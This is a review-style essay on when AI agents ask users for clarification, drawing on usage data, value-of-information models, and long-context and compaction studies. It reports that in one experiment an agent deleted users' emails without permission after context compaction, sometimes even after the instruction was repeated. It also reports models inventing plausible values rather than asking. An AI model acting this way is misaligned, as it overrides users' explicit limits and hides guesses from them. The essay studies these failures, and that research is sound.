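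Anthropic also found that more complex tasks do not always involve more contact with people. On its public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures include approvals and human instructions as well as questions from the agent. Claude Code, by contrast, stops to ask for clarification more often on complex tasks. The difference is probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of actions one by one.

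### How often coding agents ask in public projects

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent and more detailed record. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had agreed to publish their logs. By September 2026 the dataset contained more than 229,000 user prompts and about 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code.

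Baumann and colleagues count by turn, meaning everything the agent does between a user's prompt and its reply. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, whether the agent or the human wrote nearly all the code. Across the dataset, agents used the dedicated question tool 8,601 times, about once every 232 tool calls. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and objected to the result after about 46% of turns.

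Baumann and colleagues found that agents asked few questions and users objected often, and suggested that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. That may be right, but an objection doesn't prove that a question would have helped. They counted changes of mind and bug reports as objections, and an agent can't prevent either by asking about the original request. A language model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with human experts on whether a prompt was an objection in 79% of test cases.

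Claude Code asked questions much less often in this dataset than in Anthropic's study, a difference that Baumann and colleagues call surprising. Developers who volunteer to publish their sessions are probably more experienced than most and may leave less out of their prompts, which could explain part of the difference. The counting method may also matter, because a count of calls to the question tool would miss an agent that ends its reply with "Which version did you mean?" The rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per session. Sessions in this dataset contain about 13 prompts on average, so a 3% chance of a question per turn gives about a one in three chance per session, if the turns are independent.

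One comparison in the appendix shows why agents may appear more hesitant in longer turns. Agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted to understand or test existing code, a ratio of 2.5. But the writing turns were also longer, averaging 6.3 minutes compared with 3.5, so the ratio per minute of work is only about 1.4. More time to run into a question may therefore explain much of the difference, as it may with Anthropic's complex goals.

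### What the public logs could show about depth

The time charts in this dataset show changes over calendar time, not within a run. From January to September 2026, Claude Code's median turn lasted about 20 seconds, while one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. The share of turns in which it stopped to ask for clarification stayed fairly stable. This is some evidence that versions released during those months did not ask much less than older ones, although the users and their projects also changed.

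Baumann and colleagues found that agents begin a turn by reading and searching, and later move on to editing files and running build commands. The researchers describe no similar trend for questions. They note that a question is rarely the last tool call in a turn, but this is expected because the agent continues working after it receives the answer, usually with more tool calls.

It is easier to tell when users intervene. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends planning, though such calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Users often step in after they have seen the plan but before the agent has changed any files, when a correction takes little work. That would be a good time for agents to ask for help too, but these figures don't show whether they do.

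Averages over all turns are of little use for studying long runs. The dataset has only about nine tool calls per prompt, so the 3% figure mostly reflects short turns and would barely change if an agent stopped asking altogether after step 40.

The logs preserve the order of the tool calls, so a researcher could calculate the ask hazard at each position and look separately at turns of 40 steps or more. Estimates based on 8,601 questions would be far more precise than estimates based on 75. The needed-ask probability would be harder to estimate, because nobody has marked which details were missing from the prompts. If a user later supplied such a detail in a correction, that would be a rough sign that the detail had been missing from the start. This method would miss the details that the agent guessed correctly and the wrong guesses that the user didn't notice.

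## When asking less is the right response

In the 300 unscripted sessions, agents asked for help less in the second half of a run, although most of the agents that hadn't asked were still missing a detail. Asking less is a fault only if an answer would still be worth the interruption. Sometimes it wouldn't be, because the agent has already worked out the answer or can no longer make much use of it.

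### The decision rule

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from receiving an answer now, before subtracting the cost of asking. An agent should ask when this value exceeds the cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the rule into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then works out how good its best action would be now, and how good its best action would be after each possible answer to a question, weighting the answers by how likely they are:

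value of information = average result after an answer − result of acting now.

It subtracts the cost of each question and asks the one with the highest remainder, provided that the remainder is positive.

Suppose the agent with the quarterly report thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager's "Q1" means the calendar quarter, and a report is worth 1 if it covers the right months and 0 otherwise. Acting now is worth 0.6 on average and acting after an answer is worth 1, so the answer is worth 0.4. If the agent later reads the company's budget file and becomes 97% sure that "Q1" means the fiscal quarter, the answer is worth only 0.03. If each question subtracts 0.05 from the total value, the agent should ask in the first case but not in the second.

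Whether an agent should ask for help depends on the stakes as well as on how uncertain it is. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess about an animal earns 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earns 10, so the same uncertainty justifies accepting a much larger penalty to ask about the patient. Their procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty.

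An agent can also be very unsure about something that doesn't affect its decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes 43 planning tasks in which a solver calculates how much each missing fact matters. The score, from 0 to 1, is the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best blend, so it scores 0. The true price of maltose changes the best blend and scores 0.093.

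These scores depend on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, an early return time for one vehicle scores 0.353 for an agent that has only the company's records, but 0.007 for one that has learned the other missing facts. The score for a 25-minute limit on rides rises from 0 to 0.141 under the same change. Earlier answers can therefore make a later question pointless or make it worth asking.

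### The committed share

Gulati and colleagues add the work that the agent has already done. Their committed share, C(t), is the fraction of actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. At the start it is zero, and the agent can use an answer in everything it does. By time t, a share C(t) of its work depends on a guess. If the agent can't undo that work, an answer can improve only the rest, so

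value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

In the quarterly report example, all but the first two of the 30 steps depend on the choice of quarter. The committed share is 28/30, or 93%, so an answer at step 30 is worth at most 7% of what it was worth at the start.

That seems far too low for this case. The agent could change the dates in its script, rerun it, redraw the charts and rewrite the paragraph about February in perhaps six steps. The assumption that agents can't undo committed actions suits emails and payments much better than files. The bound also assumes that 93% of the actions account for 93% of the value, which Gulati and colleagues argue for informally but don't prove.

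The definition has another problem early in a run. If an agent's first action depends on the missing detail, the committed share is already 100% and the bound puts the value of an answer at zero, even though nearly the whole task remains. Dividing by the number of actions in the full run would avoid this, but the agent doesn't know that number in advance.

An answer may be worth less than this upper bound if the agent uses it badly. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) argues that models often treat a late clarification as a patch to their existing answer, so traces of the old interpretation survive even when the correction is short, recent and explicit. An agent that learns at step 30 that the manager meant July to September might rebuild the table but leave in the paragraph about February.

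### What late answers were worth

To measure how the value of an answer changes during a task, Gulati and colleagues supplied answers at fixed points. They used 84 shortened tasks: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions. In one condition, the model had complete instructions. In the other six, the instructions lacked a detail, which the model either never received or received after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it needed on average with complete instructions.

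GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted those from MCP-Atlas, for 6,048 runs in total. The agents had no ask tool. The user gave the detail in a message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

The table shows the share of task-model pairs in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | No answer | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Pairs |
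|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 18 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 23 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 28 |
| MCP-Atlas, context | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 65 |
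| TheAgentCompany, constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 50 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 31 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 24 |
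| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 12 |

Success fell most for answers about the goal on MCP-Atlas, from 0.78 (14 of 18 pairs) with an early answer to 0.39 (7 of 18) with a late one. The late answer made no difference, since agents that never received an answer scored 0.40. On SWE-Bench Pro, a late answer about the goal helped less than an early one but was still useful. Success was 0.86 with an early answer, 0.71 with a late one, and 0.46 without any.

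The table in the study by Gulati and colleagues doesn't support their abstract's claim that an answer of any type after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. Of the 22 results at 70% and 90%, 12 are above the result with no answer (including all eight on SWE-Bench Pro), four are equal to it and six are below. The largest shortfall, 0.20 for background knowledge on MCP-Atlas, amounts to one pair out of five. The best evidence of harm is for inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90%, where success was 0.08 lower than with no answer, or about two pairs out of 28. Elsewhere in the paper, Gulati and colleagues write that there is no sharp point after which an answer becomes useless.

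All the samples are small. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints, only up to 30% of the run, and only in tasks that agents had always failed without the detail. The pair counts for SWE-Bench Pro are also puzzling. They add up to 88, although 18 tasks and three models make only 54 pairs and the researchers say they assigned each pair to a single kind of missing information.

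Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks needed only one action when the instructions were complete. In those tasks, all five answers arrived after the first action, even those meant to arrive late. Gulati and colleagues kept these tasks to preserve the sample size, which makes the decline look flatter than it would in longer runs.

One of the paper's examples suggests that undoing work isn't always the obstacle. A user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but without further guidance all three models produced JSON, which is meant mainly for programs. When the request for CSV came 10% of the way through the task, the agent used CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in JSON. Converting a finished JSON file to CSV is usually a small job, so an agent that fails at this point is failing to revise work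 it could still change.

### Applying the rule halfway through

Suppose a user would accept one extra failure in 20 tasks to avoid being asked a question in each of them. The agent should then ask only if the answer would raise its success rate by more than 0.05. Halfway through the run, an answer about the goal raises success on MCP-Atlas from 0.40 to 0.44, a gain of 0.04, so the agent shouldn't ask. On SWE-Bench Pro, the answer raises success from 0.46 to 0.67, and the gain of 0.21 is well above 0.05, so the agent should ask.

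An agent that followed this rule on MCP-Atlas would ask at 10% or 30% of the run, where the gains are 0.38 and 0.10, but would not ask from the midpoint on. Its needed-ask probability would fall to zero even though its judgment was sound. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain is at least 0.21 at every point tested, so the same agent should be willing to ask at all of them.

The MCP-Atlas decision is fragile. If one more of the 18 pairs had succeeded, the gain at the midpoint would have been about 0.10 and the agent should have asked. The standard error of each midpoint gain is about 0.15, assuming the pairs are independent. The success measure also allows three attempts, but a user normally gets one, and an answer may help more or less in a single run.

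People's answers are less complete than the messages in this experiment. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which people answered an agent's questions about a planning task. When the agent had submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the replies from an ordinary simulated user. If 43% of answers were useless in the same way, the midpoint gain on SWE-Bench Pro would drop from 0.21 to about 0.12, which is still enough to justify asking. On MCP-Atlas, the gain at the 30% point would drop to just under 0.06, which is barely enough.

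Delay also wastes work. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the answer came 10% of the way through the task, agents had already taken an average of 0.7 actions that the full instructions would have made unnecessary. When it came at 90%, the average was 10.4. These figures are upper limits on the wasted work, because some of the actions were useful exploration. The waste is a reason to ask early, but it isn't a reason to avoid asking late, because the agent can't recover the effort by staying silent. An agent that stays silent to protect work it has already done is making a different mistake, which is a form of commitment to an earlier plan.

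### What an interruption costs

A fixed penalty of 0.05 is a simplification, because how much an interruption disrupts a person depends on what they are doing. *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey) found that the moment at which people were interrupted within a task affected their emotional state and their view of the system that interrupted them. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) compared interruptions at breaks between parts of a task where predicted mental workload was low or high. People interrupted at the low-workload breaks returned to their work faster and were less annoyed.

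Timing also affects how much interruptions disrupt programmers. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) analysed 4,910 task logs from 17 professional developers and surveyed another 132. The disruption depended on whether the interruption came early or late in the task, and on whether the developer or someone else had caused it.

These studies concern how far the person is into her own task, not how far the agent is into its task, but the two may be related. When a manager has just asked for a report, she is probably still at her desk and thinking about it. Forty minutes later she may be in the middle of something else, so the same question disrupts her more. This would justify asking less as the task goes on, even if answers stayed just as useful. But none of these studies involved AI agents, and the effect would disappear for a user who waits and watches the run. Agents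 do react to signs that the user is busy, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the LHAW tests when a note described the user as a busy executive.

### When waiting is better than asking

An agent can usually wait to see whether it needs help, but the basic rule only compares asking now with never asking. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered unaided from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer, and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. When an agent on the desktop tasks visibly recognised its error and recovered, it often needed only a step or two. Missing details differ from errors, because more effort won't help an agent discover a preference that the user never wrote down. But if an agent can easily look something up, it has a reason to do that before asking.

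Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out how this affects the best time to stop. In his model, a small language model can hand its work to a stronger one, and at each step it updates its estimate of its own chance of success. Let q be the stronger model's chance of success, γ the cost of handing over, κ the cost of each further step, L the cost of a wrong answer and T the last step. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L on average. Finishing alone costs (T − t)κ plus L times the chance of failure. If these were the only two choices, the small model should hand over whenever its estimate was below

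threshold at step t = q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The confidence below which an agent should hand over a task falls as the end approaches, because handing over saves fewer steps. With the costs in Shaikh's simulation, this threshold falls from 0.828 at step 1 to 0.75 at step 40. A model that is 80% sure of success should therefore hand over at step 1 but not at step 40.

The best policy changes considerably when the small model can also continue for one step and decide again. If the penalty per step is small (κ = 0.002), gathering evidence is worthwhile, so the threshold starts at only 0.02, rises to 0.08, and jumps to 0.75 at the last step. If the penalty per step is larger than the penalty for handing over, the threshold is 1 until the last step, when it falls to 0.75. At an intermediate penalty (κ = 0.02), it stays near 1 for 20 steps, drops to about 0.20 around step 37, and rises again to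 0.30. Shaikh retracts his claim in an earlier draft that the thresholds never fall.

There is no general rule that a sensible agent becomes more or less willing to ask as it goes on. Even if the confidence threshold below which it asks rises, it won't necessarily ask more, because its confidence usually rises too when it is on course to succeed. The analogy with asking a person is loose, since the stronger model takes over the whole job and the steps in the simulation are single tokens. But the finding that overconfidence makes a model ask for less help when it needs more probably carries over. When Shaikh added failing cases that looked like successes, until these made up 30% of the failures, the small model handed over in 37% of cases instead of 47%, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

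### Other work and a busy person

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider an agent that can look for a missing detail in old records, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the detail. If p is the probability that the records contain the detail and α the chance that one search finds it when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

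pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds is 30% at first but only 8% after three failures. An agent with nothing else to do becomes more willing to ask as its searches fail, and should ask after a certain number of failures. In one example, it should ask immediately if notifying the person is at most 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, but only after three failed searches if notifying is 8 times as bad.

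An agent may ask sooner if it has other work to do. Wang and colleagues compare an agent that has one unit of independent work left with one that has none. Suppose one search settles whether the records contain the detail, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. Notifying the person, getting an answer and waiting one period each cost 1. If p is between 0.42 and 0.525, the agent with no work left should search first, while the agent with work left should ask at once and keep working. At p = 0.5, the extra work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

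An agent could therefore be right to ask less as it finishes its other work. Early on, it can do something useful while the person answers. Later it would only be waiting, so it may as well check the records first. This doesn't apply to the many agents that stop completely when they ask. The model also leaves out the committed share, because its agents never build anything on a guess. In practice, some of the work an agent does while waiting may depend on the answer.

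The right time to ask for help can depend on other agents. If several agents share one person, each answer keeps the others waiting. In one example, the person should answer agent A before agent B when only those two need help, but B before A when a third agent also needs help, even though neither A nor B has changed. A researcher who looked at only one agent's log might mistake a sensible delay for reluctance.

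### Several questions or one batch

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do better to ask all their questions at once, as they might if answers are worth most at the start. It used 5,251 problems, called MT-InfoSeek, in which several missing values together determine the answer. In logic and gene regulation problems, models usually collected enough information more often when they spread the same number of questions over several turns than when they asked them in one batch. But in simple mathematics problems, models that could ask only one question per turn often stopped too early and guessed.

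An answer can show which question to ask next. In medical problems, for example, whether pain is acute or chronic affects which examination matters. Models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they ended up with all the information they needed. A good agent will therefore sometimes have a reason to ask another question after its first.

But Huang and colleagues treat all questions as equally burdensome, and a person may find one message with three questions less annoying than three separate messages. If each interruption carries a penalty of 0.05 successes and the questions themselves add nothing to it, the total penalty is 0.15 for three messages and 0.05 for one. Spreading the questions out would have to raise success by more than 0.10 to be worthwhile.

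The same study gives a reason to be suspicious when an agent stops asking after one answer. In logic problems that required two missing values, models underestimated the number of missing values about four times as often as they overestimated it. A model that underestimated would stop asking before it had every value it needed, and its log would look the same as that of a model that had them all.

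### A test for a justified decline

An experimenter can separate the two cases by copying a run at a step where the agent is missing a known detail and has seen enough to notice the gap. Some copies continue with the detail supplied and others continue without it. The difference in their success rates is the value of an answer at that step. A third group doesn't receive the detail but has an ask tool, and the experimenter uses its questions to estimate the needed-ask probability. The instructions should state the penalty for asking a question, for example a deduction from the agent's score.

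The decline is justified if the needed-ask probability falls only at steps where the value of an answer is below the stated cost. If it falls at steps where the value is above the cost, the agent is probably failing to ask when it should. The experimenter should follow the third group for several more steps, because an agent that expects to find the answer itself has a good reason to wait. That reason no longer holds if the agent's searches fail and it still submits work that depends on a guess.

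The agent has to estimate the measured value because it can't see it, so the test should also check whether its questions track that value. Tang and colleagues paired useful facts with similar-sounding facts that didn't change the best plan. Four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the useless ones, which suggests they only weakly distinguished between the two. Comparing such pairs at different depths would show whether an agent drops the useless questions first or asks less about everything.

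An answer may also have little value late in a run because the agent can't revise its work properly. To check this, the experimenter could give the same files and the same late answer to a fresh copy of the model without the earlier conversation. If the fresh copy succeeds much more often, the original agent may be right not to ask, because it would use the answer badly, but it still has a defect that needs fixing.

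By this standard, the fall in asking in the 300 unscripted sessions doesn't yet count as a failure. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models asked at the wrong times, but they take the best times from results pooled across all three task collections. The sessions used only tasks from TheAgentCompany, where answers about the goal never raised success and answers about inputs raised it by 0.02 to 0.06. If an answer had to raise success by more than 0.05 to justify asking, only one of the ten combinations of timing and missing information would have qualified. However, agents rarely completed these tasks even with full instructions, so complete success is a poor measure of an answer's value. Using the collection's partial credit for checkpoints instead might reveal gains that complete success misses.

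## Early uncertainty losing influence in a long context

The dilution hypothesis, that an early doubt loses influence as the context fills up, depends on four premises:

1. The agent can notice the gap early in the run.
2. It records its doubt weakly, perhaps in a single sentence, or not at all.
3. Text added later competes with that record.
4. The agent chooses its next step as if it had never had the doubt.

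In the quarterly report example, a single "for now" competes with more than two dozen later steps, most of them based on January to March. The first premise fails for the many gaps that agents notice only after they start exploring, so dilution can't begin until the agent has opened the file that reveals the gap. Most of the relevant research concerns the third premise and measures how well models perform tasks in long contexts. It doesn't measure whether they ask questions, so the fourth premise is largely untested.

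### A fixed amount of attention

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads, small units that work in parallel. To help produce the next token, a head compares the current position with every token in the context and gives each one a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens.

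The head mixes information from the tokens in proportion to these weights, so every new token takes some weight from the others.

Suppose one token carries the doubt, and its score is 8 points higher than the scores of n other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is

e^8 ÷ (e^8 + n),

or about 0.75 when n is 1,000, 0.23 when n is 10,000 and 0.03 when n is 100,000. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the weight falls from 0.60 at step 2 to 0.09 at step 30, although the doubt matters as much as before.

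*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a relevant token keeps its weight only if its advantage grows with the logarithm of the context's length. To stay at 0.75 with 100,000 competitors, the advantage in this example would have to rise from 8 to 12.6. By the reasoning in *LaPA²* (2025), the expected share of attention for a sentence with no advantage is its length divided by the length of the context, so a 20-token sentence would receive 1% at step 2 and 0.07% at step 30.

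*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured dilution in a small model trained to find the document that answers a query. As documents were added, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. On one standard set of queries, the model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents but only 0.2% of the time from 10,000. It was trained on 256 documents at a time, so the 10,000-document test went far beyond its training. The result shows that dilution happens, but not how severe it is in the much larger models that run agents.

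Real models can do better than the toy case, partly because most of the text in an agent's log has nothing to do with dates and so competes less strongly for attention. If the other tokens scored 3 points lower, it would take 20 times as many to have the same effect. A model also has many heads, and only some of them need to find the right sentence. In the small model, individual heads picked out the right document more often than the final answers did.

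Designers can also make attention depend on length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the toy case, an advantage of 8 at 1,000 tokens would grow to 13.3 at 100,000, and the doubt's weight would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single adjustment doesn't suit every head. But when Gollapudi and colleagues combined this kind of scaling with a filter that limited how many documents some layers considered, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20%. That was about as accurate as a conventional search model built on the same base.

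A small attention weight doesn't always mean a small effect either. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that attention can spread out without changing the final prediction, because models rescale each layer's output. If the irrelevant text adds almost nothing to that output, rescaling restores the weakened signal from the relevant text. Rescaling probably wouldn't have helped the document-finding model, because irrelevant documents had replaced the right one in its attention output and kept the output about the same size.

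### Three ways to lose a doubt

Sometimes an agent never writes its doubt down. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites tests in which models that lacked a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking. If the agent with the quarterly report had typed in the dates for January to March, its context would contain no statement of doubt for later text to dilute. It would become less likely to ask as soon as it had written a definite date, not gradually over the next 30 steps.

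An agent may also write the doubt down and then give it too little weight, as in the toy case, or the program that runs the agent may delete the doubt, usually when it replaces the history of the run with a summary. A researcher can tell these cases apart by searching the text that the model received at each step. If the doubt is still there at step 30, the problem is how the model used it.

Doubts that appear only in a model's private reasoning are especially easy to lose, because some programs clear old reasoning to save space. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing earlier reasoning before a model summarised its work. GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as before.

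### Doubts that stay in the context

Early evidence that a request loses influence came from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*. They had models write plans for stacking blocks and for trips. They then blanked out the question and measured how much less probable each step of the plan became:

influence on a step = probability with the question − probability without it.

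The earlier steps of the plan stayed in place for both measurements. The question had less influence on later steps, and longer plans failed more often. Xie and colleagues compare this with "lost in the middle", Liu and colleagues' name for models' tendency to use information at the start and end of a context better than information in between.

Part of the decline has a more innocent explanation, which is that the earlier steps already reveal much of the goal, so the model has less need to ask. A half-written plan to visit three cities in Texas makes it fairly clear what the traveller asked for. But an agent's earlier steps record its assumption without recording its doubt. In the quarterly report example, the file names show that the table covers January to March but not that the agent was unsure.

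"Lost in the Middle" doesn't fit the hypothesis well. A doubt raised at step 2 of 30 is near the start of the context, where models find information most easily. The effect should weaken a doubt raised at step 15 more.

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could recall a detail from much earlier in the context. They split each of 56 web tasks in two, so that the second half relied on a detail from the first. For example, an agent that had looked for hotels near a particular airport might then have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the halves, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long.

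Without the insertions, agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate had fallen from 44.4% to 2.7%. o4-mini, a reasoning model, still succeeded 21.2% of the time, although the abstract describes a fall to below 10%. The set-up may have made the drop larger, because each agent began the second half on the last website from the unrelated tasks and had to find its way back. The table shows how often agents found their way back at different context lengths.

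| Model | Succeeded | Returned to the right site but failed | Didn't return to the right site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 25% | 27% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 21% | 72% |
| Llama 4 (up to 75,000 tokens) | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 37% | 41% |

In the table, between about half and three-quarters of each model's failures involved not returning to the right site. This seems to contradict Albayaydh and colleagues, who attribute the failures mainly to loops and forgotten goals rather than failed retrieval. One agent remembered that it was looking for cruises on Carnival's website but forgot the route from Miami to the Bahamas. It ran a general search and declared the task finished. Asking the user would have recovered the route, but the test scored only whether agents reached the required pages, so it doesn't show whether they would have asked.

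Competition for attention can't be the only reason long contexts cause trouble. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. With 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the researchers masked the filler so that it received no attention. Gemini, however, did slightly better on grade-school mathematics with up to 30,000 spaces as filler.

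A longer context may not always make an agent ask for help less. In one example, the researchers added 25,000 spaces to a simple algebra problem, and a model then wrongly concluded that it needed more information. An agent that made this mistake might ask an unnecessary question.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, recorded the errors a small model, Qwen3-8B, made at each step of a 400-entry ledger. For each entry, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before. It never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, since it could continue from its own last line. After step 200, it missed 4% of repeated codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 entries earlier, and 25% of those that had last appeared 150 entries earlier. It missed only 10% of those from 300 entries earlier, perhaps because their previous appearances were near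 the start of the context.

The model therefore kept track of a number it rewrote at every step but sometimes missed a code it had read once. This resembles the difference between an agent's working assumption and its original doubt. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each entry, the count failed in all 20 runs, while the sums stayed about as accurate as before. A shorter block listing the codes already seen also made the count fail every time, so useful text can be as harmful as irrelevant text. The design doesn't separate the effects of elapsed steps, context length and the number of codes to remember.

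Newer models also do worse in long contexts, though by different amounts. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on contexts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens, and those that reason before answering started with higher scores and lost a smaller share of them. In *Staying on Task* (2026), performance fell by an average of 62.8% between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the best model's accuracy fell from 0.909 to 0.554. *LOCA-bench* (2026) keeps an agent's task the same while enlarging the environment it has to explore. Agents generally did worse as the environment grew, although managing the context better helped.

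A longer context can also help. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher with a 1-million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one throughout 12-hour runs, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points at the end. The benefit of having more of the history available seems to have outweighed the extra competition for attention. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) and *ProgramDistill* (2026) also find that context length alone doesn't explain why agents do worse on longer tasks.

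### Doubts that a summary deletes

When the context is nearly full, many programs have the model summarise the run so far, discard the history and continue from the summary. This is called compaction, and it is the default in the programming agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that information discarded by compaction does not reach the model in later steps. An agent might find some of that information again in a file, but passing doubts are seldom recorded in files.

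Summaries are likely to leave out this kind of doubt. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that summaries tend to overemphasise whatever the log repeats, and *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that they drop exceptions and edge cases first. *KVMem* (2026) adds that two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose the manager confirms the calendar quarter in one run and the agent guesses it in another. Both summaries might read "the report covers January to March", and the agent could no longer tell whether it needed to ask.

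Salle and colleagues tested what recent models leave out when they summarize their context. In a programming test, the first message stated three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Summaries lacked an average of 0.9 rules after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth, although the models were instructed to keep constraints. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. A typical summary by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.5 rules, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

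Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions. The summaries kept 81% of the users' instructions overall, but they lost 36% of those about how to work and only 6% of those about what to build. They suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task rather than what they need to do it correctly. A doubt about the quarter is more like an instruction about how to work, because the agent can finish the report without it.

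An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether an agent consults a person. The user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a prompt to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Those 13 are hard to explain by the instruction being dropped or diluted, since it was in the latest message.

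In a larger test, Wang and colleagues found that summaries of long histories kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Some of the histories were artificial. In one set, each history joined an average of 128 separate conversations, and a model might reasonably assume that an instruction from an old conversation no longer applied. But in real programming runs, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

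These experiments tracked users' instructions, not doubts the agent had expressed. A doubt may be even easier to lose, because nobody has told the model that it matters. But compaction probably didn't cause the fall in asking in the 300 unscripted sessions. At 1,000 tokens per step, even the longest tasks in that collection would typically fill only about 49,000 tokens. Current models have room for several hundred thousand, and programs usually don't compact the context until it is at least 90% full.

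### Easily found facts and late gaps

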